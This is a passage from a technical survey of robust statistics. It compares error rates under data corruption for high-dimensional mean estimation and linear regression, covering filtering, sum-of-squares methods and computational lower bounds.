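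| Error pattern | Average squared error | Root-mean-square error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by 1 on 1% of cases | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Wrong by 0.1 on all cases | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both patterns satisfy a guarantee of 0.01 on the squared error, so that guarantee alone does not imply an average absolute error below 0.1. Taking the square root gives the exact average absolute error only for the second pattern, and the attack on the rare direction produces the first. Under that attack, √ε is correct for the root-mean-square error but ten times too large for the average absolute error.

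The adversary cannot push the error above a linear rate by spreading the corruption across groups, at least when every record belongs to exactly one group and the learner predicts the average response in each. Suppose group i holds a fraction p_i of the data, and the adversary changes responses in that group amounting to a fraction ε_i of the whole dataset. The group's average moves by at most ε_i/p_i. The average absolute error weights each group by its size, so it is at most the sum of p_i·(ε_i/p_i), which equals the sum of the ε_i, or ε. When features overlap, an error in one direction can affect others, so a linear rate needs a separate proof.

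*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts from two guarantees for robust regression. Let ξ be the smallest average squared feature value in any direction, and σ the noise level. The first guarantee is that, with unlimited data, the error in the coefficients is at most of order σε/ξ. The second is that the average squared prediction error is at most of order σ²ε, even if ξ is zero. In the rare-direction example, ξ is about 0.01. With ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and constants set to 1, the first guarantee allows an error of 1 in that direction, and the second allows an average squared error of 0.01. The same attack reaches both limits. A √ε appears only when we take the square root of the second bound.

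The small absolute error is also an average over cases like those in the data. If the predictions will be used mainly in the rare direction, the relevant error is close to 1. This problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, where the learned policy influences which situations come up. Many algorithms in that field subtract a penalty from predictions with little support in the data.

### Lower bounds that are too weak

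Sometimes the upper bound is tight and the lower bound is loose. A lower bound built from two normal distributions, like those of Diakonikolas and Kane and of Peng and Neykov, cannot capture the extra error that corruption can cause when tails are heavier.

When a paper has an upper bound of σ√ε and a lower bound of σε, a good next step is to try the distribution that makes the upper-bound proof exact in the lower-bound argument. If the class of distributions being studied includes that distribution, the lower bound rises to σ√ε and matches the upper bound. If the class excludes it, as an assumption of normality does, the upper bound is the better place to look for an improvement.

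The upper and lower bounds on a learner's error can both be loose. Chaudhuri and colleagues bound the error in estimating the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution when the data have different corruption rates. Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √d, and they think neither can be tight in every case. The simpler form of their lower bound is too weak even when all records have the same corruption rate. Their upper bound grows without limit as d increases in a setting where earlier work obtained error rates that do not depend on d.

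### A checklist for comparing two bounds

A gap between an upper and a lower bound is an open problem only if the answer to all of these questions is yes.

1. Do both bounds assume the same class of clean distributions? In its review of linear regression, *RobustLDS* (2026) lists an error of order ε for standard normal features next to one of order √(d/m + ε), up to logarithms, for M-estimators, which fit the data by minimising a chosen loss over m records. The second result rests on different assumptions about the features and the noise, so the two rates do not contradict each other, and the first does not prove that the second is loose.

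2. Do they allow the same adversary? Besides the difference between adding and replacing records, the unit of corruption may differ. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) measures corruption by a cumulative level ζ, and for linear MDPs the corruption term in its bound is of order dζ/n. This is linear in ε only if each corrupted record adds a bounded amount to ζ. An adversary who can change a record without limit can make ζ as large as desired with a single record.

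3. Do they measure the same error? Squares are the commonest trap, but an average over cases also differs from a worst case, and an error in coefficients differs from an error in predictions. The rare direction above gives 1, 0.1 or 0.01 for a single attack, depending on the measure.

4. Do they allow the same computing budget? A lower bound for fast algorithms says nothing about slow ones. *RobustLDS* cites a 2019 result by Diakonikolas and colleagues on algorithms that see the data only through approximate averages. In robust regression, these need about d² records to reach an error of √ε. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) builds a hard case for efficient algorithms from normal data, in which the features shift along one hidden direction by about √ε times the response. The √ε in such a construction comes from the limits on computation, and an exhaustive search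 may do better.

5. Do the data cover the same ground? If d groups are equally common, an adversary can spend the whole budget on one of them and raise its contamination rate to dε, as Zhang and colleagues point out. With ten groups and ε = 0.001, one group can be 1% corrupted. A bound that averages over the groups and a bound for the worst group can then differ by a factor of ten, even if both are linear in ε.

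## What fast algorithms can reach

Searching for a resilient set gives the best power of ε in any number of dimensions, but it would take far too long on a real dataset. A fast algorithm here is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of records n and the dimension d.

One-dimensional estimators are fast, but applying one to each of d coordinates can multiply the error by √d. For example, suppose each record has 10,000 independent normal coordinates with variance 1, and 1% of the records are corrupted. The coordinate-wise median can then be off by 0.0127 in each coordinate, for an overall error of 0.0127 × √10,000 = 1.27.

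Discarding records that lie far from the centre doesn't help much. A clean record in this example is about √d = 100 away from the mean, because 10,000 small deviations add up. The adversary can put all the outliers at distance 100 in one direction, no further out than the clean records, and shift the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1. Diakonikolas and Kane note that putting all the outliers on one side can also increase the error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the records, by a factor of √d.

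Tukey's median avoids this loss because it takes every direction into account, but it is NP-hard to compute, so most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm for it exists. A cruder method estimates the mean along a finite set of directions and combines the estimates, but the number of directions it needs is exponential in d.

Until 2016, every known fast estimator lost a factor of about √d. Lai, Rao and Vempala then reduced this loss to a power of log d, and Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues removed the dependence on d.

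### The filter

Their method works because most outliers do no harm. Outliers in random directions roughly cancel, and those that shift the average also increase the variance. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, a shift of s adds about s²/ε to the variance in the direction of the shift. The attack at distance 100 raises the variance in its direction from 1 to about 100. The direction of largest variance is easy to compute because it is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix.

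If the clean data have variance 1 in every direction, the filter runs as follows.

1. Compute the sample mean, the sample covariance matrix and its top eigenvector v.
2. If the variance along v exceeds 1 by no more than a tolerance λ, stop and output the mean.
3. Otherwise, project every record onto v and remove records whose projections lie too far from the mean.
4. Return to step 1 with the remaining records.

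Step 3 is delicate because some clean records also have large projections. For normal data, the filter looks for a cutoff beyond which there are several times as many records as clean data could produce. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that such a cutoff exists whenever the variance is too large, and that at least two thirds of the records beyond it are corrupted. Each pass removes these records and so leaves the data cleaner.

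With heavier tails there may be no such cutoff, so the filter removes records at random. It takes the εn records with the largest projections and removes each with probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean along v. Corrupted records account for at least half of the total squared distance in this group, so on average the filter removes at least as many corrupted records as clean ones. With probability at least 2/3, it removes at most a 6ε share of the clean records over the whole run. Each pass always removes the farthest record, so the loop must end. In experiments with real data, a few passes were usually enough.

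When the filter stops, some corrupted records may remain, but they can add only about λ to the variance. Shifting the mean by s adds about s²/ε to the variance, so these records can shift the mean by at most about √(ελ).

### Why it matters whether the covariance is known

How small the learner can make λ depends on what it knows about the clean data. Suppose they are normal with variance 1. The most extreme 1% of values along any direction contribute about 0.085 to the variance, and in general the most extreme ε share contributes of order ε·log(1/ε). The filter cannot tell such records from outliers, so λ has to be of this order. The error is then of order

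√(ε × ε·log(1/ε)) = ε√(log(1/ε)),

or roughly 0.03 at ε = 0.01.

If the learner knows only that the variance is at most 1, the clean data might have no variance along v. The outliers could then add a full unit of variance without exceeding the bound, so λ = 1 and the error is √ε, or 0.1. This is the spiked distribution from the lower bound for means, so the filter's error here is within a constant factor of the best possible.

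With known covariance and k bounded moments, the most extreme ε fraction of the data contributes at most about ε^(1−2/k) to the variance, and the filter's error is of order ε^(1−1/k). So heavy tails alone do not prevent the filter from attaining the limit. The table gives unsquared errors for unlimited data, with constants omitted.

| What the learner knows about the clean data | Filter | Limit with unlimited computing time |
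|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 | √ε | √ε |
| Variance exactly 1, k bounded moments | ε^(1−1/k) | ε^(1−1/k) |
| Variance exactly 1, sub-Gaussian tails | ε√(log(1/ε)) | ε√(log(1/ε)) |
| Variance exactly 1, normal | ε√(log(1/ε)) | ε |
| Variance unknown, k bounded moments | √ε | ε^(1−1/k) |

The filter also needs little data. About d/ε² records are enough for sub-Gaussian data with known covariance, and about d/ε records, up to logarithmic factors, are enough if the learner assumes only bounded variance. A small gap remains between the error fast algorithms reach and the best possible error for normal data, and the gap is much larger when the covariance is unknown.

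### Statistical queries and the missing logarithm

For normal data with known covariance, the filter's rate exceeds the limit by a factor of √(log(1/ε)). This factor is 2.1 at ε = 0.01 and 3.0 at ε = 0.0001, so the gap matters more for theory than for practice. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (2017, first circulated in 2016), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart gave evidence that no fast algorithm can close the gap under contamination in total variation.

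Their evidence concerns statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a bounded function of a single record and receives the function's average over the data distribution, accurate to within a stated tolerance, without access to individual records. The filter is one such algorithm, because each entry of a covariance matrix is an average. Most standard techniques in machine learning also qualify, including local search and the method of moments. The best-known exception is Gaussian elimination, which solves exact systems of equations.

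The lower bound for statistical query algorithms requires no unproved assumption. Any such algorithm needs more than polynomial time to improve substantially on an error of ε√(log(1/ε)). The same paper describes a statistical query algorithm that reaches an error of order ε by filtering on higher moments, and its running time nearly matches the lower bound. The bound limits only running time, and slow statistical query algorithms can succeed with close to the smallest possible number of records.

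The hard datasets in the proof look like standard normal data in every direction except one, which the learner doesn't know. Along that direction, the clean mean is shifted by s, and the adversary chooses the corrupted records so that the low-order moments still match those of a standard normal distribution. Queries about means and covariances therefore give no information about the direction, and there are too many directions to try them all.

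A rough calculation with two moments gives the possible size of s. To bring the average back to zero, the corrupted records must lie about s/ε on the other side, which adds s²/ε to the variance. The adversary has to cancel this increase and can do so by deleting the most extreme clean records. Deleting a share ε lowers the variance by about ε·log(1/ε), up to a constant, so s can be of order ε√(log(1/ε)). At ε = 0.01, the calculation gives s = 0.029. The full proof must also match higher moments, but the variance already gives the rate.

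The gap reappears in private estimation, where an estimator's output can depend only slightly on any single record. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, showed that private estimators with a very high success probability are automatically robust, so the statistical query bound applies to them too. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, found a further gap when the target is the average of the clean sample instead of the distribution's mean. For normal data and a fixed privacy level, a slow private estimator can come within about d/n of that average. A fast one has an additional error of about (d/n)^(3/4), and they give evidence that this error is unavoidable if the estimator must succeed with very high probability. Both terms vanish as n grows, so this gap does not change the contamination term.

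### An adversary who cannot delete

Under Huber contamination, the adversary cannot delete the extreme clean records. Mixing in a share ε of outliers dilutes the clean variance from 1 to 1 − ε, which leaves room for only ε of extra variance. In the same calculation, setting s²/ε = ε gives s = ε, or 0.01 instead of 0.029. The larger error comes from the adversary's power to delete clean records rather than from seeing the sample, since the lower bound already holds for contamination in total variation, where the adversary never sees the sample.

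In 2018, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found a fast algorithm with an error of order ε under Huber contamination. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) clearly explains its main idea, multi-directional filtering.

An ordinary filter checks one direction at a time. About 1% of clean normal records have a squared projection above 6.6, where the average is 1, so the filter must tolerate outliers up to roughly that size. As ε shrinks, the cutoff grows like log(1/ε), which produces the extra factor. But a clean record is unlikely to be extreme in several perpendicular directions at once. If five directions all have too much variance, the filter can add up each record's squared projections along them. Only 1% of clean records have a total above 15, or 3 per direction. For ε = 0.0001, using nine directions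 instead of one lowers the cutoff from 15 to under 4 per direction.

The algorithm uses about log(1/ε) directions and works in two stages.

1. While at least that many perpendicular directions have variance above 1 + Cε, for a constant C, it removes records whose combined projections are too large.
2. Once fewer such directions remain, it estimates the mean along them by brute force and uses the ordinary average everywhere else.

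Brute force takes time exponential in the number of directions, but there are only log(1/ε) of them, so the running time is a power of 1/ε. In all other directions the excess variance is of order ε, so the outliers can shift the average by only √(ε × ε) = ε.

The 2018 algorithm needed far more data and time than an ordinary average. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) reduced the sample size to d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and made the running time almost linear in the size of the dataset. Their algorithm picks its directions at random, so that the adversary cannot place outliers in directions the filter does not check. If the random directions are repeatedly almost the same, a few directions must dominate the variance. The algorithm then sets one of these aside and continues with the rest. The paper extends the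 result to linear regression.

Huber contamination alone is not enough to guarantee the linear rate. For general sub-Gaussian data, the limit is ε√(log(1/ε)), although the linear rate extends to some symmetric distributions. The fast algorithm also requires the covariance to be known, at least approximately. For normal data with unknown covariance, the 2018 work gives an algorithm with error of order ε, but its running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial.

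If at most s coordinates of the mean are nonzero, a slow algorithm needs on the order of s·log d records, up to factors in ε. The 2024 algorithm is fast and keeps the error linear in ε, but it needs about s²·log d/ε² records. Georgiev and Hopkins cite a result that fast robust algorithms do need about s² records under a variant of the planted clique conjecture, which is that certain dense clusters in random graphs are hard to find.

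### Bounded moments and sum-of-squares proofs

The gap is larger when the learner knows that k moments are bounded but does not know the covariance. With k = 4 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the error is about 0.032, and the filter reaches an error of 0.1. To do better, an algorithm has to check the fourth moment in every direction as well as the variance. An eigenvector gives the direction of largest variance, but no known fast method finds the direction of largest fourth moment for arbitrary data.

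It may still be possible to prove that the fourth moment is small in every direction without finding the worst one. Let X be a random record with mean μ, and let v·(X − μ) be its deviation along a vector v. For an even k, the k-th moments are *certifiably* bounded by B if the polynomial

B^k·‖v‖^k − E[(v·(X − μ))^k]

is a sum of squares of polynomials in v. A sum of squares is never negative, so this proves the moment bound for all directions at once. Finding such a sum is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that fast algorithms can solve.

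If a record's coordinates are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, its fourth moment along v is 3‖v‖⁴ − 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴). Subtracting this from 3‖v‖⁴ leaves 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴), which is a sum of squares. This proves that the fourth moment is at most 3 along every unit vector, in any dimension, without a search over directions.

*Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares (2017)* describes an estimator based on such certificates. It looks for a modified dataset that differs from the given one in at most an ε share of the records and has certifiably bounded moments. By the resilience argument, the mean of any such dataset is within order ε^(1−1/k) of the clean mean. Searching all modified datasets would take too long, but a semidefinite program can replace the search because the steps of the resilience argument also have sum-of-squares proofs. This closes the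 gap for certifiable distributions, in polynomial time for each fixed k.

Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, gave evidence that bounded moments without certifiability are not enough. They start from the small-set expansion problem, which is to distinguish a network containing a small set of nodes that a random walk rarely leaves from one where a walk starting in any small set almost always leaves at the next step. The small-set expansion hypothesis is that this problem is NP-hard.

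The reduction uses the network's eigenvectors to turn each node into a point, then scales the points so that the average squared projection is 1 in every direction. If a share ε of the nodes forms a set that a random walk rarely leaves, their points lie about 1/√ε out in a common direction, like the spike in the lower bound for means. If there is no such set, no group of that size lies nearly as far out on average. The average squared projections are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only second moments cannot distinguish the two cases.

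Hopkins and Li used this connection to prove that certifying moments is hard under the small-set expansion hypothesis. Even distinguishing a dataset with a very large fourth moment from one whose first hundred moments are all as well behaved as those of a normal distribution is hard. Certifying resilience is hard too. These results rule out extending the existing methods, but an estimator might not need to certify anything. Hopkins and Li also proved directly that no fast algorithm can estimate with error much smaller than √ε for resilient distributions, assuming a stronger version of the hypothesis in which the badly connected set is unique. Researchers have hardly tested that version.

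Statistical query bounds could not have supplied this evidence, because the statistical query model counts the queries but not the computation that follows them. For each fixed k, polynomially many queries are enough to reach error ε^(1−1/k), although every known way of turning the answers into an estimate takes exponential time.

*SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) proves that every sub-Gaussian distribution has certifiably bounded moments of every even order k, with B proportional to √k. Many researchers had suspected that some sub-Gaussian distributions were not certifiable, and the result was previously known only for special families, such as distributions with independent coordinates. The proof improves the best fast guarantee for general sub-Gaussian data from √ε to ε^(1−1/k) for any fixed k,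 with a running time and sample size that grow quickly with k.

The proof shows that the certificates exist but does not construct them. If there were none, then by duality there would be a *pseudo-expectation* that violates the moment bound. A pseudo-expectation is a rule that assigns a number to each polynomial and never assigns a negative number to a square. Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the worst violation over all such rules by rewriting it as the maximum of a family of linear functions of the data. By a theorem of Talagrand, the average of this maximum for sub-Gaussian data is at most a constant times its average for normal data. Certificates for normal data were already known.

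This is consistent with the hardness results, because their hard distributions have well-controlled moments only up to some fixed order, whereas a sub-Gaussian distribution has bounds on all its moments. Bounds up to order about d, ignoring logarithms, would be enough. If the learner can assume only that four or a hundred moments are bounded and does not know the covariance, the theorem does not apply, and the evidence for a barrier at √ε still holds.

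Even for sub-Gaussian data, a fast algorithm needs many records to get close to the linear rate. Statistical query bounds indicate that for an error of ε^(1−1/t), the number of records must grow like d to a power proportional to t. If that power were exactly t, then with d = 100 and ε = 0.0001, an error of 0.001 would take 100 million records and an error of 0.00025 would take 10²⁰. A learner who knows the covariance avoids this growth, because the ordinary filter reaches an error of ε√(log(1/ε)) with about d/ε² records.

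## Linear regression when features and responses are both corrupted

In linear regression, each clean record pairs a feature vector x of d numbers with a response

y = ⟨w, x⟩ + z.

The learner estimates the coefficients w. The product ⟨w, x⟩ is w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the noise z has mean 0 and variance σ². The adversary replaces an ε fraction of the pairs (x, y) and may change the features, the response or both. It is the strong adversary except where a result is for Huber contamination.

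The rates below are for unsquared error, in units of σ. The parameter error, rescaled by the clean covariance, is the square root of the squared prediction error, so its exponent on ε is half as large.

### Why a robust loss function is not enough

Least squares fails because one wild response can move the estimate by any amount, just as one wild value can move an average. The traditional remedy is a loss function that grows more slowly for large residuals. Least absolute deviations, for instance, minimises the sum of |y − ⟨b, x⟩| over all records. This works well against corrupted responses but not against corrupted features.

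Suppose 10,000 clean records have a single feature, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the true slope is 2. The adversary adds one record with x = 10,000 and y = 0. If the fitted slope moves away from 0 by a small amount δ, the absolute loss on the bad record rises by 10,000δ. The loss on each clean record can fall by at most |x|δ, and the clean values of |x| sum to about 8,000, so the total loss on the clean records can fall by at most about 8,000δ. Moving away from 0 therefore always increases the total loss, and the fitted slope is exactly 0 whatever the clean responses are.

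The Huber loss, quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, fails in the same way. It limits the effect of a large residual, but a record's effect on the slope is the capped residual times x, and x has no cap. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) reviews classical breakdown results showing that one record with bad features and a bad response can have an unbounded effect on both estimators.

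Pensia and colleagues fix these estimators by cleaning the features first. They filter on x alone, ignoring y, until no direction has too much variance, and then minimise the Huber loss on the remaining records. The filter limits the combined effect of the remaining bad features in any direction, and the Huber loss limits the residual that multiplies each feature vector in the gradient. If the clean features have mean zero, identity covariance and k ≥ 4 bounded moments, and the noise is independent of them, the error is of order ε^(1−1/k). For normal features it is of order ε√(log(1/ε)). The method needs only slightly more than d records, apart from factors that depend on the desired accuracy.

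Some losses work better than others after filtering. For least absolute deviations, the proved error bound is on the order of the average noise magnitude, however small ε is. Pensia and colleagues remove most of this error by adding a final robust mean estimation step.

### What the clean features must satisfy

Bounded variance is enough to guarantee an error of √ε when estimating a mean, but it guarantees nothing in regression. Suppose the only feature is 0 in 99% of the clean records and ±10 in the rest, so that its variance is 1. All the information about the slope is then in 1% of the records, and an adversary with ε = 0.01 can turn data from y = x into data from y = −x, even if there is no noise. Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, used a similar example to prove that, for any ε, the error can be as large as the signal if we assume only bounded variance.

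The standard assumption that excludes such cases is *hypercontractivity*. For every direction v, the k-th moment of the features must be at most a constant times the matching power of their variance:

E[⟨v, x⟩^k] ≤ C · (E[⟨v, x⟩²])^(k/2).

In the example, the fourth moment is 100 and the variance is 1, so C would have to be 100. At ε = 0.0001, the same construction requires C = 10,000. If C is fixed and ε is small enough, the adversary cannot corrupt all the records that carry information about a direction.

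Normal features satisfy the condition for every k. For normal features and noise, Gao (2020) proved that the best possible error is of order

σ(√(d/n) + ε),

as *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) reports. The estimator that attains it maximises *regression depth*. For a candidate b and a direction v, take the share of records in which ⟨v, x⟩ and the residual y − ⟨b, x⟩ have the same sign. At the true coefficients, this share is one half in clean data, whatever v is. The depth of b is the smallest such share over all directions. Because only signs matter, a record with x = 10,000 counts no more than any other.

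Because this rate includes ε, consistent estimation is impossible unless ε goes to zero as the data grow, as *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) also notes. The ε term sometimes vanishes against a weaker adversary who can change only the responses. The remaining problem is speed, since known methods for maximising regression depth take exponential time.

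### The first fast algorithm and its exponent

*Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this problem. The paper starts from a slow procedure that fits least squares to every subset of (1 − ε)n records and keeps the fit with the smallest loss. Even this procedure does not obviously work, because a subset that includes outliers might have a smaller loss than any clean subset and still give a useless fit.

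Their main lemma rules this out for hypercontractive features. If two distributions are within total variation distance ε, a linear function with small squared loss on one also has small squared loss on the other. Every step of the proof has a sum-of-squares version, so a semidefinite program can replace the search over subsets, as in mean estimation, provided the features have certifiably bounded moments. If the clean responses contain no noise, the algorithm recovers the correct linear function to any desired precision, even with some records corrupted.

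With noise, the error is of order ε^(1/2−1/k), so it is never smaller than order √ε, however light the tails are. Klivans and colleagues argued in 2018 that this dependence on ε was optimal, but in 2020 Bakshi and Prasad obtained smaller errors and listed the earlier rate as suboptimal.

Bakshi and Prasad's algorithm runs in polynomial time and achieves the same error rates as the slow estimator of Zhu and colleagues. The rate is ε^(1−1/k) if the noise is independent of the features and ε^(1−2/k) if it is not. In the dependent case, w denotes the coefficients of the best linear fit to the clean distribution. The table gives the unsquared errors at ε = 0.01, with constants set to 1.

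| Result | k = 4 | k = 8 | Limit for large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and colleagues, 2018 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Bakshi and Prasad, any noise | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| Bakshi and Prasad, independent noise | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.01 |

The last column understates the error because the constants grow with k. For normal features, Bakshi and Prasad choose k near log(1/ε) and get an error of ε·log(1/ε), which is 0.046 at ε = 0.01. With that k, their algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time.

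### Why independent noise gives a better power

The improvement over the 2018 work comes from using the fact that, at the best least-squares coefficients, the residuals are uncorrelated with the features. Let P₁ be the clean distribution and P₂ another permitted distribution within total variation distance ε of it, both with feature covariance Σ. Let w₁ and w₂ be their best coefficients, and let u = w₁ − w₂.

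1. Under P₁, the average of x·(y − ⟨w₁, x⟩) is zero. It follows that, for any direction v, the average of ⟨v, x⟩·(y − ⟨w₂, x⟩) under P₁ is exactly vᵀΣu.
2. Under P₂, the average of that same product is zero, because w₂ is the best fit there.
3. The two distributions share all but an ε share of their mass, and the shared part contributes equally to both averages. So vᵀΣu can only come from the parts where they differ.
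4. Hölder's inequality bounds what an ε share of the mass can contribute to the average of a product of feature and noise. If the product has m bounded moments, the bound is of order ε^(1−1/m).
5. Setting v = u turns the left side into the squared prediction error between w₁ and w₂. Dividing by its square root leaves a bound on the parameter error. (The residual in step 1 uses w₂ instead of w₁, which adds a small multiple of the same error, and for small ε it can move to the left side.)

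The two rates follow because m is k for independent noise but may be only k/2 for dependent noise.

When k = 4 and ε = 0.01, the moment condition allows a feature to be about 3.2 in 1% of the records, and the same is true of the noise. If the feature and the noise are dependent, both can be this large in the same records. Their product is then 10, and this 1% contributes 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the average product. If they are independent, the noise in the records with large features is usually about 1, and the contribution is 0.01 × 3.2 = 0.032.

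Bakshi and Prasad's lower bound for dependent noise uses this coincidence. The feature x is ±3.2 with total probability 1%, and uniform between −1 and 1 otherwise. In one distribution, y always equals x, while in the other, y is 0 when x = ±3.2 and equals x otherwise. The distributions differ in 1% of the records, but their best slopes are 1 and 0.77. The resulting predictions differ by 0.15 in root mean square, so a learner who cannot tell the distributions apart must be off by at least 0.076 in one of them. Adding the same standard normal noise to every response changes neither slope and makes the distributions no easier to distinguish. The noise level is then about 1, so √ε is the best possible rate for dependent noise when k = 4.

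For independent noise, the proof of the ε^(1−1/k) lower bound uses a feature that is large in an ε fraction of the records and almost zero in the rest. For k = 4, this feature's hypercontractivity constant is about 1/ε, as in the example with features of ±10. The proof therefore does not establish this bound for features with a fixed constant, and a better rate may be possible for them.

A model with an intercept has a simpler lower bound. The intercept is the coefficient of a feature that always equals 1, so estimating it amounts to estimating a mean. When the noise has k bounded moments, corruption can hide a shift in the mean of order σε^(1−1/k), with fixed constants. Bakshi and Prasad's theorems don't cover this case because they assume every feature has mean zero.

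### Independence as a polynomial inequality

An algorithm cannot simply impose independence on its candidate solutions. Independence is a property of whole distributions, and a semidefinite program can handle only polynomial constraints. Bakshi and Prasad noticed that their proof uses independence only once, to split the moment of a product. They therefore replaced it with the condition that, for every direction v and every even r up to k,

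E[⟨v, x⟩^r · z^r] ≤ C · E[⟨v, x⟩^r] · E[z^r].

This condition is called *negatively correlated moments*. Independent noise satisfies it with C = 1. Some dependent noise also satisfies it, such as noise that tends to be smaller where the features are large. The rate gets worse only if large noise and large features tend to occur together.

The slow version of the algorithm searches for a modified dataset and a coefficient vector b that satisfy four conditions:

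1. The modified dataset agrees with the given one on at least (1 − ε)n records.
2. Its features and residuals are hypercontractive.
3. The residuals are uncorrelated with the features, so that b is the least-squares fit.
4. The features and residuals have negatively correlated moments.

The original clean dataset satisfies all four conditions with high probability, so a solution exists. Klivans and colleagues imposed only the agreement condition and used hypercontractivity only in the analysis. The other conditions limit the search to datasets where the five-step proof applies.

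In a finite sample from a heavy-tailed distribution, the highest moments may be too unstable for condition 4 to hold in its original form. Bakshi and Prasad therefore replaced the moments on the right side of the inequality with powers of the variances, which are stable and, by hypercontractivity, large enough. A semidefinite program then finds a pseudo-distribution over solutions, and the learner outputs the average of b under it. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is impractical for large d, because the number of records it needs grows like d to a power proportional to k, and its running time is a further power of that number.

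### Nearly linear time

*Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler method, gradient descent, which improves a guess b step by step. Each record has its own gradient, (⟨b, x⟩ − y)·x, and on clean data the average gradient is Σ(b − w), which is zero only when b equals the true coefficients w. Each step therefore requires estimating a mean, and the algorithm does this with a robust mean estimator.

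It does this by weighting the records to minimize the largest second moment of the gradients in any direction, with no weight much larger than 1/n. Outliers that shift the average gradient also increase this second moment, so they receive little weight. The algorithm then takes a step in the direction opposite the weighted average gradient and repeats.

The guarantee depends on the *condition number* κ of the features, the ratio of their largest to smallest variance across all directions. (Elsewhere in the theory of policy learning, κ stands for a relative condition number, a different quantity.) If the features have bounded fourth moments relative to their variance and the noise has variance at most σ², the error is of order κ√ε·σ. This requires about d/ε records and ε below a constant times 1/κ². If κ is bounded, the rate is √ε.

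With bounded-variance noise, that square root is unavoidable under these assumptions because they allow an intercept. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' lower bound uses a single feature equal to 1 and the spiked distribution as noise. Pensia and colleagues achieve error ε^(1−1/k) with noise that is just as heavy-tailed. The two results are consistent because capping large residuals affects slopes and intercepts differently. If x has mean zero and is independent of the noise z, the average of x times any function of z is zero, so capping does not bias the slopes. It can still bias an intercept if the noise has a long tail on one side.

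If both features and noise are sub-Gaussian and the features have identity covariance, one more step reduces the error to ε·log(1/ε)·σ. After the main algorithm, the learner's guess b is within about √ε·σ of w. The learner computes the residuals on fresh records and multiplies each by its feature vector. On clean data, these products have mean exactly w − b and covariance close to σ² times the identity. As in mean estimation, the learner can use this nearly known covariance to detect outliers, because those that shift the average substantially also raise the variance in some direction. The learner finds new weights for the products and adds their weighted average to b.

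For normal features, Pensia and colleagues' rate is smaller by a factor of √(log(1/ε)). At ε = 0.01, it is 0.021 rather than 0.046. The difference comes from the tails of the product of the residual and the features. A product of two sub-Gaussian variables can have heavier tails than either variable, and its most extreme ε share then contributes about ε·log(1/ε) to its average. The Huber loss caps the residual, so the product's tails are no heavier than those of the features.

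"Nearly linear" means nearly linear in the size of the dataset, n × d. The proved running time in the heavy-tailed case is about nd·κ/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is a trillion at ε = 0.01. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note that better solvers would reduce this factor to a logarithm.

### A linear rate for normal features

Until 2023, no known polynomial-time algorithm achieved an error of order ε, even for normal features and noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues then found one for Huber contamination in their work on multi-directional filtering. They assume that the features have mean zero and identity covariance and that the noise is normal, though σ may be unknown. The result extends to any known covariance, because the learner can transform the features to have identity covariance, but the learner can't do this when the covariance is unknown.

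The algorithm reduces regression to estimating the mean of a normal distribution. It first runs an existing algorithm to estimate w to within about σε·log(1/ε), and subtracts that estimate's predictions from the responses. It must then find the remaining coefficient vector u, whose length is at most about 0.046σ at ε = 0.01.

Consider the clean records with a given response y. Because features and response are jointly normal, the features of these records are also normal, with

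mean u·y/(σ² + ‖u‖²) and covariance I − uuᵀ/(σ² + ‖u‖²).

The slice's mean points in the direction of u. At y = σ it is almost exactly u/σ, so estimating it to within ε determines u to within σε. The slice's covariance is nearly the identity, as the algorithm for means requires. The variance along u is below 1 by only about ‖u‖²/σ², or 0.002, which is less than the tolerance of order ε. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate because without one, the slice's covariance could be far from the identity.

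The learner cannot use only the records with one exact value of y, because there would be too few of them and the adversary could put all the outliers there. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead keep each record with a probability that depends on its response. If such a rule keeps a quarter of the clean records, for example, at most about a 4ε fraction of the retained records are corrupted, so the corrupted fraction grows by only a constant factor. The whole procedure needs about d/ε² records, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in almost linear time.

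Under strong contamination, the filtered Huber estimator's error rate is ε√(log(1/ε)), a factor of √(log(1/ε)) above the limit of order ε. The evidence that fast algorithms cannot remove such a factor is for mean estimation, not linear regression.

### If the covariance is unknown

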